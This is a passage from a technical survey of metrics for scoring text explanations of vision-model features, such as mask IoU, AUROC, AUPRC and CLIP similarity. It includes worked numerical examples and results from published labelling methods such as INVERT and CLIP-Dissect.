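| train tracks | the tracks | 50 | 35 | 35/55 = 0.64 |
| train tracks | the tracks and the train | 150 | 38 | 38/152 = 0.25 |
| train tracks | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0/40 = 0 |
| train | the train | 100 | 5 | 5/135 = 0.04 |
| railway scene | the whole image | 576 | 40 | 40/576 = 0.07 |

The wrong explanation "train" scores higher than the correct one when the segmenter fails to find the tracks. "Railway scene" also scores higher, although it gives little information about where the feature is active.

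Segmentation is likely to fail when an explanation mentions written words. Zhang and colleagues found one feature for the word "Barcelona" on street signs and another for "Los" on traffic signs. To score explanations of these features fairly, the segmenter would have to read the signs and mark only the word that the explanation names. If it marks every sign, a correct explanation gets a low score, possibly the same as a wrong explanation that names a different word.

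Other explanations describe a property of the whole picture, or something a viewer infers from it. Zhang and colleagues report a feature linked to happiness that responds to people celebrating. They found another that responds both to people eating and to the word "hungry", and when they amplified it, the model told a story about greed. An outline of the people or the food would not be the region of "happiness" or "greed". Artistic style, blur and distance from the camera raise the same difficulty.

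For explanations that describe whole scenes, the IoU may not depend on which scene is described. If the segmenter marks the entire image, the union is the entire image and the intersection is the feature mask, so the IoU is the share of patches on which the feature is active. A feature active on 115 of the 576 patches would get 0.20 for "beach", and also for "desert" if the segmenter marked the whole image for that phrase too.

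Zhang and colleagues show example features with their activated regions and remark that some have relatively low IoUs even though their explanations are semantically accurate. This is plausible, but a few examples are not enough to estimate how many of the low scores in the full study are due to the segmenter. They also give no IoU cut-off below which an explanation counts as wrong.

An evaluator can separate the causes of a low IoU by inspecting the concept masks before looking at the activations. If the mask for "train tracks" misses visible tracks, the segmentation is wrong. If the mask is good but the feature is active elsewhere, the explanation is probably wrong, or the feature may be one of the displaced ones that Han and colleagues describe. If nobody can say what the correct mask would look like, IoU is the wrong metric for that explanation. Reporting how often the segmenter returns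 an empty mask would also help, since every empty mask adds a zero to the average.

### Changing the segmenter

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations* gives some idea of how much the segmenter matters. La Rosa and Gilpin generate masks for concepts the user chooses, then search for logical formulas in each of five activation ranges, as La Rosa and colleagues had done with human labels.

Unlike GroundingDINO with SAM, the segmenters in this study receive the whole list of concepts at once and assign each pixel the most likely one. La Rosa and Gilpin tried five of them on a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes. The table gives the average IoU on two image collections, VOC2012 (50 neurons) and ADE20K (512 neurons), for the lowest and highest activation ranges.

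| Source of the masks | VOC2012, lowest | VOC2012, highest | ADE20K, lowest | ADE20K, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.219 | 0.070 |
| CAT-Seg | 0.189 | 0.051 | 0.212 | 0.079 |
| SCAN | 0.209 | 0.055 | 0.202 | 0.082 |
| SED | 0.238 | 0.051 | 0.206 | 0.081 |
| MasQCLIP | 0.269 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.075 |
| OpenSeed | 0.276 | 0.057 | 0.226 | 0.064 |

In the lowest range on VOC2012, the IoU is between 0.189 and 0.269 for four of the segmenters and 0.276 for OpenSeed. All five score far above the human labels. Earlier work found mostly uninformative default formulas in this range, so the large differences concern the explanations that matter least. In the highest range, the segmenters are within 0.007 of each other, and all score below the human labels.

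MasQCLIP has the second-highest IoU in the lowest range on VOC2012 but by far the lowest on ADE20K, so no fixed correction would make the segmenters comparable. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the low ADE20K score to a "background" label that MasQCLIP includes by default and the other segmenters lack.

The segmenter changes the explanations as well as their scores, so the spread is not purely a scoring effect. For each set of masks, the search picks the formula with the highest IoU. On ADE20K, the explanations found with CAT-Seg and with human labels shared 91% of their concepts in the second-lowest range but only 56% in the highest. Some differences are trivial, such as "CD player" in one and "video player" in the other. Others are errors, such as vertical tanks that the segmenter labels as arcade machines. Isolating the effect on scoring would require keeping the explanation fixed and changing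 only the masks.

La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that the quality of the explanations does not strictly depend on the segmenter. Their user study gives some support for this. A hundred participants rated how well the concepts matched the active regions on a scale from 1 to 5, and for the scene classifier, explanations based on CAT-Seg and on human labels both averaged 3.53. However, the participants did not compare the five segmenters, and ratings for single neurons can differ greatly even when the averages are similar.

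The choice of segmentation model matters more for specialised images. On a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species, the IoU in the highest range went from 0.042 with OpenSeed to 0.077 with CAT-Seg. La Rosa and Gilpin had refined the list of bird concepts with CAT-Seg, so the other segmenters might do better with lists refined for them.

The list affects the masks because the segmenter assigns each pixel to only one concept. If the list contains both "cat" and "animal", the segmenter can label each cat with only one of them, though both are correct. If the right concept is missing, the segmenter may assign the pixels to a wrong one. Adding a concept can also alter the masks of unrelated concepts, so an explanation's IoU can change while the explanation, the feature and the images stay the same. La Rosa and Gilpin recommend separate lists for concepts at different levels of detail. They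 also warn that these segmenters are weak on abstract concepts such as patterns, partly because their training pairs images with stock phrases like "a photo of a…", which suit objects better.

### Two features on the same patches

Even with perfect segmentation, mask IoU has trouble distinguishing features that are active in the same place. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie et al., 2026) describes SAE features that have nearly the same top images and active regions but represent different properties, such as the colour and the texture of the same plumage.

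Two features may both be active on a bird's speckled brown breast, one because it is speckled and the other because it is brown. If the segmenter outlines the breast for either word, each feature has the same IoU with "speckled" as with "brown", so swapping the two explanations would not change any score. Only images with one property but not the other, such as a photo of a plain brown bird, can show which explanation belongs to which feature.

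Gu and colleagues therefore test explanations on pairs of new images. The images in each pair are very similar overall, but one activates the feature much more strongly. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, uses the explanation to predict which image has the higher activation. Random guessing would be right half the time.

They compared this test with IoU and the CLIP score on 200 features of DINOv3, a vision transformer, using photographs of North American birds. GPT-5.6-Terra also wrote the explanations, from four sets of evidence. All four sets included the feature's top images. Some added images with low activation, and some added versions of the top images that the researchers had edited by making the feature weaker or stronger.

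| Evidence for the explainer | IoU | CLIP score | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 0.240 | 0.204 | 62.9% |
| Top images, edited versions | 0.234 | 0.202 | 64.7% |
| Top images, low-activation images | 0.248 | 0.202 | 67.3% |
| All three | 0.232 | 0.202 | 67.1% |

The share of correct picks rose by up to 4.4 percentage points while the CLIP score hardly changed. The IoU stayed between 0.232 and 0.248, and the explanations with the lowest IoU did nearly as well as the best in the pair test. Gu and colleagues conclude that the two older metrics measure only a coarse match between text and image. The 4.4-point difference is modest, though. With 1,000 pairs per row, it is roughly twice the standard error if we treat the pairs and the rows as independent.

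Co-location may explain the flat IoU. Gu and colleagues also point out that GroundingDINO may be unreliable on fine details of plumage, which lie outside its training data, though they consider it accurate for general objects such as those in ImageNet. The results do not distinguish between these two explanations, and a segmenter that was accurate on plumage would fix only the second problem.

Gu and colleagues produce the edited images with Reconstructive SAE Intervention (RecSAEI), a method meant to show what a feature represents when its location in the image does not make this clear. RecSAEI multiplies the feature's activation by a chosen factor on the patches where it is strongest, leaves the other features unchanged, and decodes the changed patch vectors back into an image. One feature's top and low-activation images suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but it could also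 have represented the tail's pose or birds in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which supports the colour interpretation.

When the evaluator saw the images themselves instead of a sentence about them, adding the edited versions to the top- and low-activation images improved its accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and vision model. On the bird photographs with DINOv3, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.8%. The method can't settle every case, because when Gu and colleagues ran the edited images back through the vision model, the edited feature's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

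## AUROC: how well activations rank images or pixels

Mask IoU depends heavily on the activation threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold because it uses only the order of the activations. It measures how often a feature is more active on an input that contains the concept than on one that doesn't.

### A probability over pairs

Pick one input that contains the concept and one that does not, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the feature is more active on the input with the concept, where a tie counts as half. With n₁ inputs that contain the concept and n₀ that do not,

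AUROC = (W + ½·E) / (n₁·n₀)

W is the number of pairs in which the input with the concept has the higher activation, and E is the number of ties. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a feature unrelated to the concept gives about 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the feature tends to be less active when the concept is present.

The name AUROC comes from another way to compute the same number. A curve plots the share of concept inputs with activations above a threshold against the share of other inputs above it, as the threshold falls from the highest activation to the lowest. AUROC is the area under this curve. The curve covers every threshold, so nobody has to choose one.

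The 4-by-4 image with the train has four train patches, with activations 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the other twelve patches, one has activation 0.5, one has 0.2 and ten have 0. Pairing each train patch with each non-train patch gives 4 × 12 = 48 pairs. The patches at 0.9 and 0.8 each rank above all twelve non-train patches, the one at 0.3 ranks above eleven, and the one at 0.1 ranks above ten. So 45 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 45/48 = 0.94. The IoU of the same image ranged from 0.25 to 0.67, depending on the threshold.

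AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so raising the top activation from 0.9 to 90 would leave the AUROC at 0.94. This makes it easy to compare features whose activations have different scales, but AUROC ignores how large the gaps between activations are.

Ties matter a lot for sparse features. Suppose an SAE latent is active on 1% of images and the explanation is unrelated to it. Both activations are zero in about 98% of pairs. Giving half a point for each tie produces the correct AUROC of 0.5, but a formula that gives ties no points would produce about 0.01.

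### Two directions and two levels

The definition above treats the concept as the truth. The evaluator can instead treat the activation as the truth, by dividing the inputs into strongly and weakly activating ones and computing the probability that a strongly activating input has a higher concept value than a weakly activating one. Unlike the first version, this one requires an activation threshold, but it allows fractional concept values. Oikarinen and colleagues call this version "AUC" and the one above "Inverse AUC", so "AUC" may refer to different metrics in different papers.

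Most published AUROC scores for vision features use whether the concept is present as the ground truth. INVERT, a labelling method described below, gets this from human image labels, while *CoSy* and Ferrando and colleagues generate images from the explanation and count them as containing the concept. In the survey by Oikarinen and colleagues, only a 2023 human study by Zimmermann and colleagues comes close to using the activation as the ground truth. Its participants saw a group of strongly activating images instead of a text explanation and judged whether a new image resembled them.

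AUROC compares pooled activations with image labels at the image level, and a heatmap with a concept mask at the pixel level, as in the train example. All the AUROC scores in the survey are at the image level. The closest to a pixel-level score is outside vision, where *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses AUROC to label neurons in a protein language model, with one activation per token of the sequence.

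Image-level AUROC does not require a threshold, but it still depends on how the activations are pooled. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), which aligns directions in a network with chosen concepts, reports AUROC for two layers of a ResNet-18. For "bed", mean pooling gave 0.687 in the second layer and maximum pooling gave 0.589. In the sixteenth layer, maximum pooling scored higher, at 0.904 compared with 0.853 for mean pooling.

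### How easy negatives raise the score

Suppose the dataset gains three more 4-by-4 images with no train. These add 48 patches without the concept, all with activation zero. There are now 4 × 60 = 240 pairs, and the same three are in the wrong order, so the AUROC rises from 0.94 to 237/240 = 0.99. At any threshold above zero, the IoU does not change, because the new patches belong to neither mask.

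Adding patches without trains can raise a feature's AUROC even though the feature is no better at finding trains. These patches are easy negatives, inputs without the concept that the feature easily ranks low, and they dilute the errors. Pixel-level scores that pool all images are especially prone to this, since most pixels in a large collection have nothing to do with any given concept. Computing AUROC separately within each image that contains the concept gives a harder test.

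For a rare concept, AUROC can be close to perfect even if the strongest activations are all on images without it. Suppose ten of 10,000 images contain the concept and rank 101st to 110th by activation, so that none of the top hundred images contains it. Each of the ten still ranks above 9,890 of the 9,990 images without the concept, so the AUROC is 0.99.

### What half an explanation costs

The same dilution hides explanations that are too specific. Suppose a feature is active, always at the same strength, on exactly the inputs that contain its concept, and these make up a share g of the dataset. An explanation that names only half of them ("black cats" for a feature that responds to all cats, say) has the following AUROC with the concept as truth:

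1. The inputs that contain the named concept make up a share g/2 of the dataset, and all of them activate the feature.
2. The remaining inputs make up a share 1 − g/2. Of these, a share g/2 of the dataset also activates the feature, which produces ties. A share 1 − g does not activate it, so these inputs rank lower, as they should.
3. The AUROC is therefore [(1 − g) + ½·(g/2)] / (1 − g/2).
4. The full explanation scores 1, so the loss is (g/4) / (1 − g/2) = g / (2(2 − g)).

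If an explanation covers half of a feature's active inputs and nothing else, its AUROC falls by 0.026 when the feature is active on 10% of inputs, and by 0.0025 when it is active on 1%. The IoU falls by 0.5 in both cases.

Treating the activation as the truth reverses the weakness. An explanation that covers all the active inputs plus an equal number of inactive ones loses only g / (2(1 − g)) in AUROC, where g is the fraction of inputs that are active. The loss is 0.056 when g is 10% and 0.005 when g is 1%. The table gives the resulting scores.

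| Explanation covers | Feature active on | AUROC, concept as truth | AUROC, activation as truth | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half the active inputs | 10% | 0.974 | 0.750 | 0.5 |
| half the active inputs | 1% | 0.997 | 0.750 | 0.5 |
| all active inputs and as many others | 10% | 0.750 | 0.944 | 0.5 |
| all active inputs and as many others | 1% | 0.750 | 0.995 | 0.5 |

Oikarinen and colleagues simulated these cases and got the same losses with the concept as truth. With the activation as truth, their losses for the overly broad explanation are about one and a half times those the formula gives (0.084 at 10%). Like the formula's losses, they shrink towards zero as the feature becomes rarer. Neither direction passes both label tests they built around these errors.

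SAE latents are designed to activate rarely, and an explanation of a polysemantic neuron can easily cover only some of the things it responds to. An AUROC of 0.99 with the concept as truth is therefore weak evidence that an explanation of such a feature is complete. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest exploring ways to combine the two directions, much as F1 combines precision and recall. For the half explanation at 1%, the harmonic mean of the two AUROCs is 0.86, so the error would at least be visible.

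### INVERT: choosing labels by AUROC

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) uses AUROC to find explanations as well as to score them. Its method, INVERT, needs image labels but no masks. It averages a neuron's activation map to get one number per image, then searches for the concept with the highest AUROC, using the concept's labels as ground truth. Like Mu and Andreas's method, it uses beam search to combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT, but it runs faster than their mask-based search because it combines one label per image instead of thousands of pixels.

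Many of Bykov and colleagues' experiments use the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with 50 validation images each. They added 473 broader categories, such as "truck", from the lexical database WordNet. Their formula for AUROC has no term for ties. This probably matters little for averaged neuron activations, which are rarely exactly equal, but it would distort the scores of sparse latents.

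As the derivation predicts, the search prefers narrow labels. Bykov and colleagues examined 50 neurons in each of four networks and found that the label with the highest AUROC was typically a single class. To get broader explanations, they require the formula to cover a minimum share of the images. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, three versions of this requirement gave:

| Minimum share | Best formula of three concepts | Share covered | AUROC |
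|---|---|---|---|
| none | recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.960 |
| 0.5% | recreational vehicle OR truck, AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.923 |
| 1% | public transport OR motor vehicle, AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.823 |

They call this a trade-off between simplicity and precision. But AUROC alone cannot show which formula describes the neuron best. The narrowest formula may score highest because it is right, or because leaving out other vehicles that activate the neuron barely lowers the score.

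INVERT also comes with a significance test. AUROC is a rescaled version of the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which tests whether two groups of numbers have the same distribution. The test's p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the neuron's activations did not depend on the concept. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a poor explanation had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's own explanations all had p-values below 0.005.

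However, the test does not correct for searching over many classes. If a neuron ranked the ImageNet images at random, the AUROC of a class with 50 images would have a standard error of about 0.04. The best of 1,000 such classes would then reach about 0.63, assuming the classes are roughly independent, and would easily be significant at the usual 0.05 level. To correct for this, *Induction Meets Biology* repeats the scoring with randomly chosen groups of tokens in place of the concepts and records the best AUROC that each neuron reaches by chance. A real label should beat this chance score rather than just 0.5.

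A search can also give the wrong label a good score if the right one is missing. INVERT first labelled another ResNet-18 neuron "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, because earlier work had shown that ImageNet models respond to Chinese watermarks. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99. Only 50 of the 50,100 images had Chinese watermarks, so AUROC can identify a rare concept if it is among the candidates.

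Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on neurons whose correct labels are known: the output neurons of image classifiers, each of which stands for one ImageNet class. INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of the neurons in three networks, while Network Dissection found it for about 19%. The test put Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because an output neuron has one value per image and no activation map, and the researchers had to make the concept masks from bounding boxes. The gap nearly disappeared in two networks that output a map for each class, where INVERT scored 98.8% and 95.2% and Network Dissection scored 95.1% and 95.2%.

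### IoU and AUROC on the same neurons

Bykov and colleagues also labelled the hidden neurons of two scene classifiers twice, once by maximising AUROC and once by maximising IoU. The images and labels came from ADE20K, one of the collections in Broden. The table shows the average scores for single labels.

| Layer | Chosen by AUROC: AUROC | Chosen by AUROC: IoU | Chosen by IoU: AUROC | Chosen by IoU: IoU |
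|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, layer 4 | 0.896 | 0.006 | 0.837 | 0.058 |
| ResNet-18, layer 3 | 0.883 | 0.001 | 0.555 | 0.012 |
| DenseNet-161, features | 0.893 | 0.002 | 0.745 | 0.036 |
| DenseNet-161, dense block 4 | 0.901 | 0.001 | 0.688 | 0.015 |

Bykov and colleagues report that maximising AUROC indirectly maximises IoU, but this holds only in a weak sense. In layer 4 of the ResNet-18, labels chosen by AUROC had a higher average IoU than random labels, but only about a tenth of the average for labels found by searching for high IoU. The researchers also note that the best explanation by one metric may not be the best by the other. Among the labels with some overlap, the correlation between a neuron's IoU and AUROC scores averaged between 0.21 and 0.34, depending on the layer.

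Part of the disagreement probably arises because narrow labels tend to get higher AUROCs. When the search could combine two concepts, the average AUROC in layer 4 rose from 0.896 to 0.997 while the IoU fell from 0.006 to 0.002. We would expect this if the search had moved to formulas that fit very few images. Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, since even on random activations, the best of a thousand labels with ten images each would reach an AUROC of about 0.8.

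Bykov and colleagues think the problem lies mainly with IoU. For one neuron in layer 4, the labels with the highest AUROC, including "throne room", "indoor apse" and "fur", matched its four most activating images well, while those with the highest IoU, such as "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", matched them poorly. For a neuron in layer 3, searching by IoU returned "car" and searching by AUROC returned "ocean". The IoU of "ocean" was 0, even though some of the neuron's most activating images showed the ocean.

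These examples show that the label with the highest IoU can describe a neuron's top images poorly. But the top images here are those with the highest average activation, the same quantity that INVERT ranks, so the comparison favours AUROC. The neuron could be moderately active all over an ocean picture without ever reaching the top 0.5% of its activations, which would give "ocean" an IoU of 0. Cars could produce a few sharp peaks that hardly affect the average. "Ocean" may then be partly right about the neuron's average activity, and "car" about its peaks.

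AUROC has a clearer chance level than IoU. It stays at 0.5 however common the concept is, whereas the chance level of IoU depends on the sizes of the masks. In an object detector whose output neurons have known labels, the right labels averaged 0.96 by AUROC and 0.84 by IoU. Wrong labels picked at random averaged 0.50 by AUROC and 0.008 by IoU.

### The precision-recall curve and its price in labels

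For rare concepts, the usual alternative is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). To compute it, we treat the concept labels as ground truth and again lower the activation threshold step by step. Each time another input with the concept passes the threshold, we record the precision, which is the share of inputs above the threshold that contain the concept. The AUPRC is the mean of these precision values.

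In the train image, the share of train patches among the patches ranked so far is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6 at the four train patches. The AUPRC is the average of these shares, 0.85. Adding the 48 empty patches doesn't change it, because they all rank below the last train patch. In the example with 10,000 images, the AUPRC is about 0.05, while the AUROC is 0.99.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that the ROC curve can mislead on imbalanced data because people misread specificity, the share of negatives that a classifier correctly rejects. If only 10 of 10,000 images contain the concept, a specificity of 99%, which sounds excellent, still means about 100 false alarms, ten times the number of images with the concept.

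In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim that AUPRC is generally better for imbalanced data. They prove that the two metrics weight ranking mistakes differently, where a mistake is an input without the concept ranked directly above one with it. Correcting any such mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but it raises AUPRC more if the mistake is near the top of the ranking.

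The train image has two of these mistakes. Swapping the patches at 0.5 and 0.3 raises the AUPRC from 0.85 to 0.92, while swapping those at 0.2 and 0.1 raises it only to 0.89. Either swap raises the AUROC to 46/48 = 0.96. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are.

This is a reason to use AUPRC for claims about what activates a feature most strongly, but AUPRC is less suited to claims about the full range of activations. It has a clear advantage for the errors in the derivation above. With the concept as truth, the half explanation loses 0.5 at any frequency, and the overly broad one loses 0.5 − g, which is 0.49 for a feature active on 1% of inputs. With the activation as truth, the half explanation loses 0.5 − g/2 and the broad one loses 0.5. For a rare feature, both errors therefore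 lower the score by about 0.5 in either direction. The loss of 0.5 − g disappears when a feature is active on half of all inputs, so Oikarinen and colleagues advise caution about using the concept as truth when the concept is very common.

A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of inputs that contain the concept. A score of 0.30 is therefore far above chance for a concept that appears in 0.1% of images, but about chance for one that appears in 30%.

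The larger obstacle is labelling. Most human studies check only a feature's top images, so raters can ignore the rest of the dataset. AUPRC, AUROC and IoU also require labels for whether the concept is present in weakly activating images. If a concept appears in 0.1% of 50,000 images, only 50 contain it, and a random sample of 1,000 would include about one. If raters labelled all 50,000 and wrongly saw the concept in 1% of the images without it, they would produce about 500 false labels, or ten for every image that contains the concept.

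AUROC requires somewhat less labeling, because using only a random sample of the images without the concept leaves its expected value unchanged. Such sampling inflates AUPRC unless weighting restores the original proportions. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest showing raters more of the strongly activating images and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Alternatively, a model can label every image, which costs far less but makes the score depend on that model's mistakes.

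## CLIP similarity between the explanation and the images

The CLIP score measures how close an explanation and the feature's top-activating images are in CLIP's embedding space. Unlike AUROC and AUPRC, it requires no labelled images, so it is practical to run on every feature in a model. However, its values are hard to interpret, and some common errors do not affect them.

### Computing the score

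CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors with the same number of dimensions, called embeddings. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how CLIP is trained. A batch of N images with their captions contains N correct pairs and N² − N wrong ones, and training raises the cosine similarity of the correct pairs and lowers that of the wrong ones. After training, a photo of a train should have a higher cosine similarity with "a train" than with "a beach".

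The score of an explanation takes five steps.

1. Embed the explanation with the text encoder.
2. Take the feature's top-activating images, usually five, and black out the patches where the feature is inactive. Cropping each image to the active region is an alternative.
3. Embed each of these images with the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine between the text embedding and each image embedding.
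5. Take the mean of the cosines.

Suppose the explanation "train tracks" has cosine similarities of 0.27, 0.25, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20 with the five images. The CLIP score is their mean, 0.236. Some papers multiply by 100 and would report this score as 23.6.

Ferrando and colleagues mask the images in step 2. Zhang and colleagues describe no masking for this metric, so they seem to compare the explanation with the whole image. Without masking, the metric doesn't require an activation map, so it also works for InstructBLIP. Its features scored 28.0 on average, compared with 17.7 for random images.

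CLIP similarity is easily confused with CLIPScore, a metric for image captions that Hessel and colleagues introduced in *CLIPScore* (2021) and that compares one caption with one whole image. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) gives its formula as 2.5 · max(cos, 0), so a cosine of 0.236 would become a score of 0.59. The two metrics also have different purposes. A caption that mentions the bird, the branch and the blossoms in an image is usually better than one that mentions only the branch, but if a feature responds to branches, mentioning the bird and the blossoms makes its explanation worse.

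### Why unrelated text and images score about 0.18

A cosine of 0.24 between an image and a text is fairly high for CLIP, because it embeds images and texts in separate regions of the space. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 images and their captions from the COCO dataset and found this separation, which they call the modality gap. All the embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the centres of the two regions are 0.82 apart. Embeddings within each region are close together, with an average cosine of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions.

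These figures give an estimate of the cosine between an image and an unrelated caption. If a is the centre of the images and b the centre of the captions, then

|a − b|² = a·a + b·b − 2(a·b)

Here a·a is the average cosine between two images, b·b is the average between two captions, and a·b is the average between an image and a caption. So a·b = (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²) / 2 = 0.15. The estimate assumes both measurements used the same version of the embeddings. The result is close to the 0.182 that Zhang and colleagues found for explanations paired with random images.

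The CLIP cosine similarity between two unrelated photographs is about twice that between a typical explanation and the images it describes. Zhang and colleagues' average score of 0.236 corresponds to an angle of 76 degrees, and their random baseline corresponds to 80 degrees.

Small differences in cosine can be meaningful because CLIP's training loss multiplies each cosine by 100 and then takes the exponential. A difference of 0.01 therefore changes the relative weight of two candidates by a factor of 2.7, and the difference of 0.054 between the average score and the random baseline corresponds to a factor of about 220. But the zero point of the scale has no useful meaning, so percentage changes in the raw score are misleading. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of layers, the CLIP score rose from 22.8 at layer 8 to 24.9 at layer 25 and 26.6 at layer 32. Between layers 8 and 32, the raw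 score rose by about a sixth, while its margin over the random baseline of 18.2 rose by about 80%. This increase may not mean that the explanations of deeper features are more accurate. Explanations that name colours tend to score low, so the average would also rise if deeper layers had more features for objects and fewer for colours.

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. The two encoders map their inputs to separate narrow regions before training, and training then keeps these regions apart. Shifting CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other raised the training loss. They also trained two models from scratch on COCO. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in one, and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the other, where they had almost closed it before training. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) disputes the first cause, reporting that a gap remains after training even in a simulation without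 the previously proposed causes. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews the competing accounts and finds that a mechanistic explanation is still missing.

For scoring, the cause of the gap matters less than its variation between models. The gap was only about 0.35 in another set of models that Liang and colleagues trained on a different collection of captions. Two versions of CLIP can therefore give quite different cosines for the same explanation and images, so a baseline from one version can't be used for the other.

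One way to correct for the gap is to subtract each modality's average embedding before computing the cosine. *Linear Alignment of Vision-language Models for Image Captioning* instead multiplies the image embedding by a learned matrix. Such corrections can also change rankings. Liang and colleagues found that shrinking the gap raised CLIP's accuracy on satellite photos from 54.1% to 56.5%, but its accuracy on the everyday objects of CIFAR-10 was highest when the gap was enlarged slightly.

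A simpler option is to leave the embeddings unchanged and report a baseline. Random images are a natural choice if the images are unmasked. With masking, they work badly for sparse features, because the mask turns a random image entirely black if the feature is inactive on it. Other features' explanations can also serve as a baseline, as in the stricter control for IoU. The margin over a strict control can be small. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, explanations produced from random directions scored only slightly lower than real ones.

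### CLIP-Dissect and similarity to a known label

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to choose labels as well. It embeds every image in the probing dataset and every word in a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words, and takes the dot product of each image embedding and each word embedding. This gives every word a concept vector with one entry per image. The method compares these vectors with a neuron's activation vector and returns the word whose vector matches best. Unlike the CLIP score, it compares the neuron with all the words at once and can use images that do not activate the neuron.

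The result depends heavily on how the method compares the two vectors. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the output neurons of a ResNet-50, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidate labels. Plain cosine similarity identified the right class for 15.9% of the neurons, compared with 95.0% for a function they call SoftWPMI. They suggest that plain cosine gives too much weight to images on which the neuron is hardly active.

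The modality gap probably contributes too. If a word's CLIP values average 0.18 over all images with a standard deviation of 0.03, its concept vector has a cosine of 0.99 with a vector whose entries are all equal. The same is true of other words with similar values, so all their concept vectors point in nearly the same direction.

SoftWPMI removes the offset. For each image x, it turns the CLIP values into probabilities p(t|x) that add up to 1 over all candidate words t. A constant added to every word's value has no effect on these probabilities. In its simpler form, WPMI, the score of a word is

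Σ log p(t|x) − λ · log p(t)

The sum runs over the neuron's top images, and p(t) measures how well the word fits, on average, the top images of the layer's neurons. SoftWPMI uses the top 100 images and gives slightly less weight to lower-ranked ones.

Suppose a neuron has two top images and λ is 1. The word "bird" has a probability of 0.4 for each image, and "branch" has 0.3. Multiplying over the two images gives 0.16 for "bird" and 0.09 for "branch", so "bird" fits better. If the average over all neurons is 0.08 for "bird" and 0.01 for "branch", however, the scores are log(0.16/0.08) = 0.69 and log(0.09/0.01) = 2.20, and "branch" scores higher. Subtracting the log of the average penalises words that fit many neurons, which the ordinary CLIP score does not do.

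Oikarinen and Weng labelled the same output neurons using images from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This is useful for finding labels, but it shows that CLIP values reflect resemblance, so a word can be the best match for a set of images even when none of them contains the thing it names.

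Oikarinen and Weng evaluated each label by measuring the cosine similarity between its text embedding and that of the neuron's class name. The calculation uses no images. They computed the embeddings with CLIP's text encoder and a separate sentence encoder, mpnet. MILAN, one of the methods they compared, is a model trained on human descriptions of top-activating images.

| Labelling method | Cosine in CLIP's text space | Cosine in mpnet's space |
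|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| MILAN | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 20,000 common words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect, ImageNet class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |

These cosines are not comparable with CLIP scores, because both embeddings are on the same side of the modality gap. Even poor labels reach about 0.7 in CLIP's text space, and large differences in accuracy can produce very small differences in cosine. In a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect found the exact label for 58.1% of the neurons and Network Dissection for 43.8%, but their average cosines in CLIP's text space were 0.911 and 0.889. The two encoders also rank Network Dissection and MILAN differently.

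Comparing a label with the correct one is possible only if the correct one is known, and for most hidden neurons it isn't. Oikarinen and Weng therefore asked crowdworkers to rate how well labels for hidden neurons fitted the ten most activating images. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57 out of 5, and randomly chosen words averaged 2.61. In a smaller study with two evaluators and a scale from 0 to 1, labels with a SoftWPMI similarity score above 0.16 averaged 0.75, and the rest averaged 0.53. So CLIP-based similarity partly predicts how people rate labels. However, the researchers chose the 0.16 cut-off using the same ratings, and the ratings covered only highly activating images.

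### A bird on every branch

The branch feature whose top five images all show a bird illustrates what the CLIP score misses. Here are some invented cosines for whole images:

| Image | Feature active? | "bird on a branch" | "branch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird on a branch (average of the top five) | yes | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Bare branch | yes | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Bird on a lawn | no | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The CLIP score uses only the first row, so it is higher for "bird on a branch", which does describe the five pictures better. A better encoder would not help, because the error shows only in the other two rows.

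Masking helps if the feature is active only on the branch and the mask hides the whole bird, but not if patches are coarse enough to include the bird's feet or self-attention has spread the activation onto the bird. Masking also cannot show that the feature is inactive on some branches.

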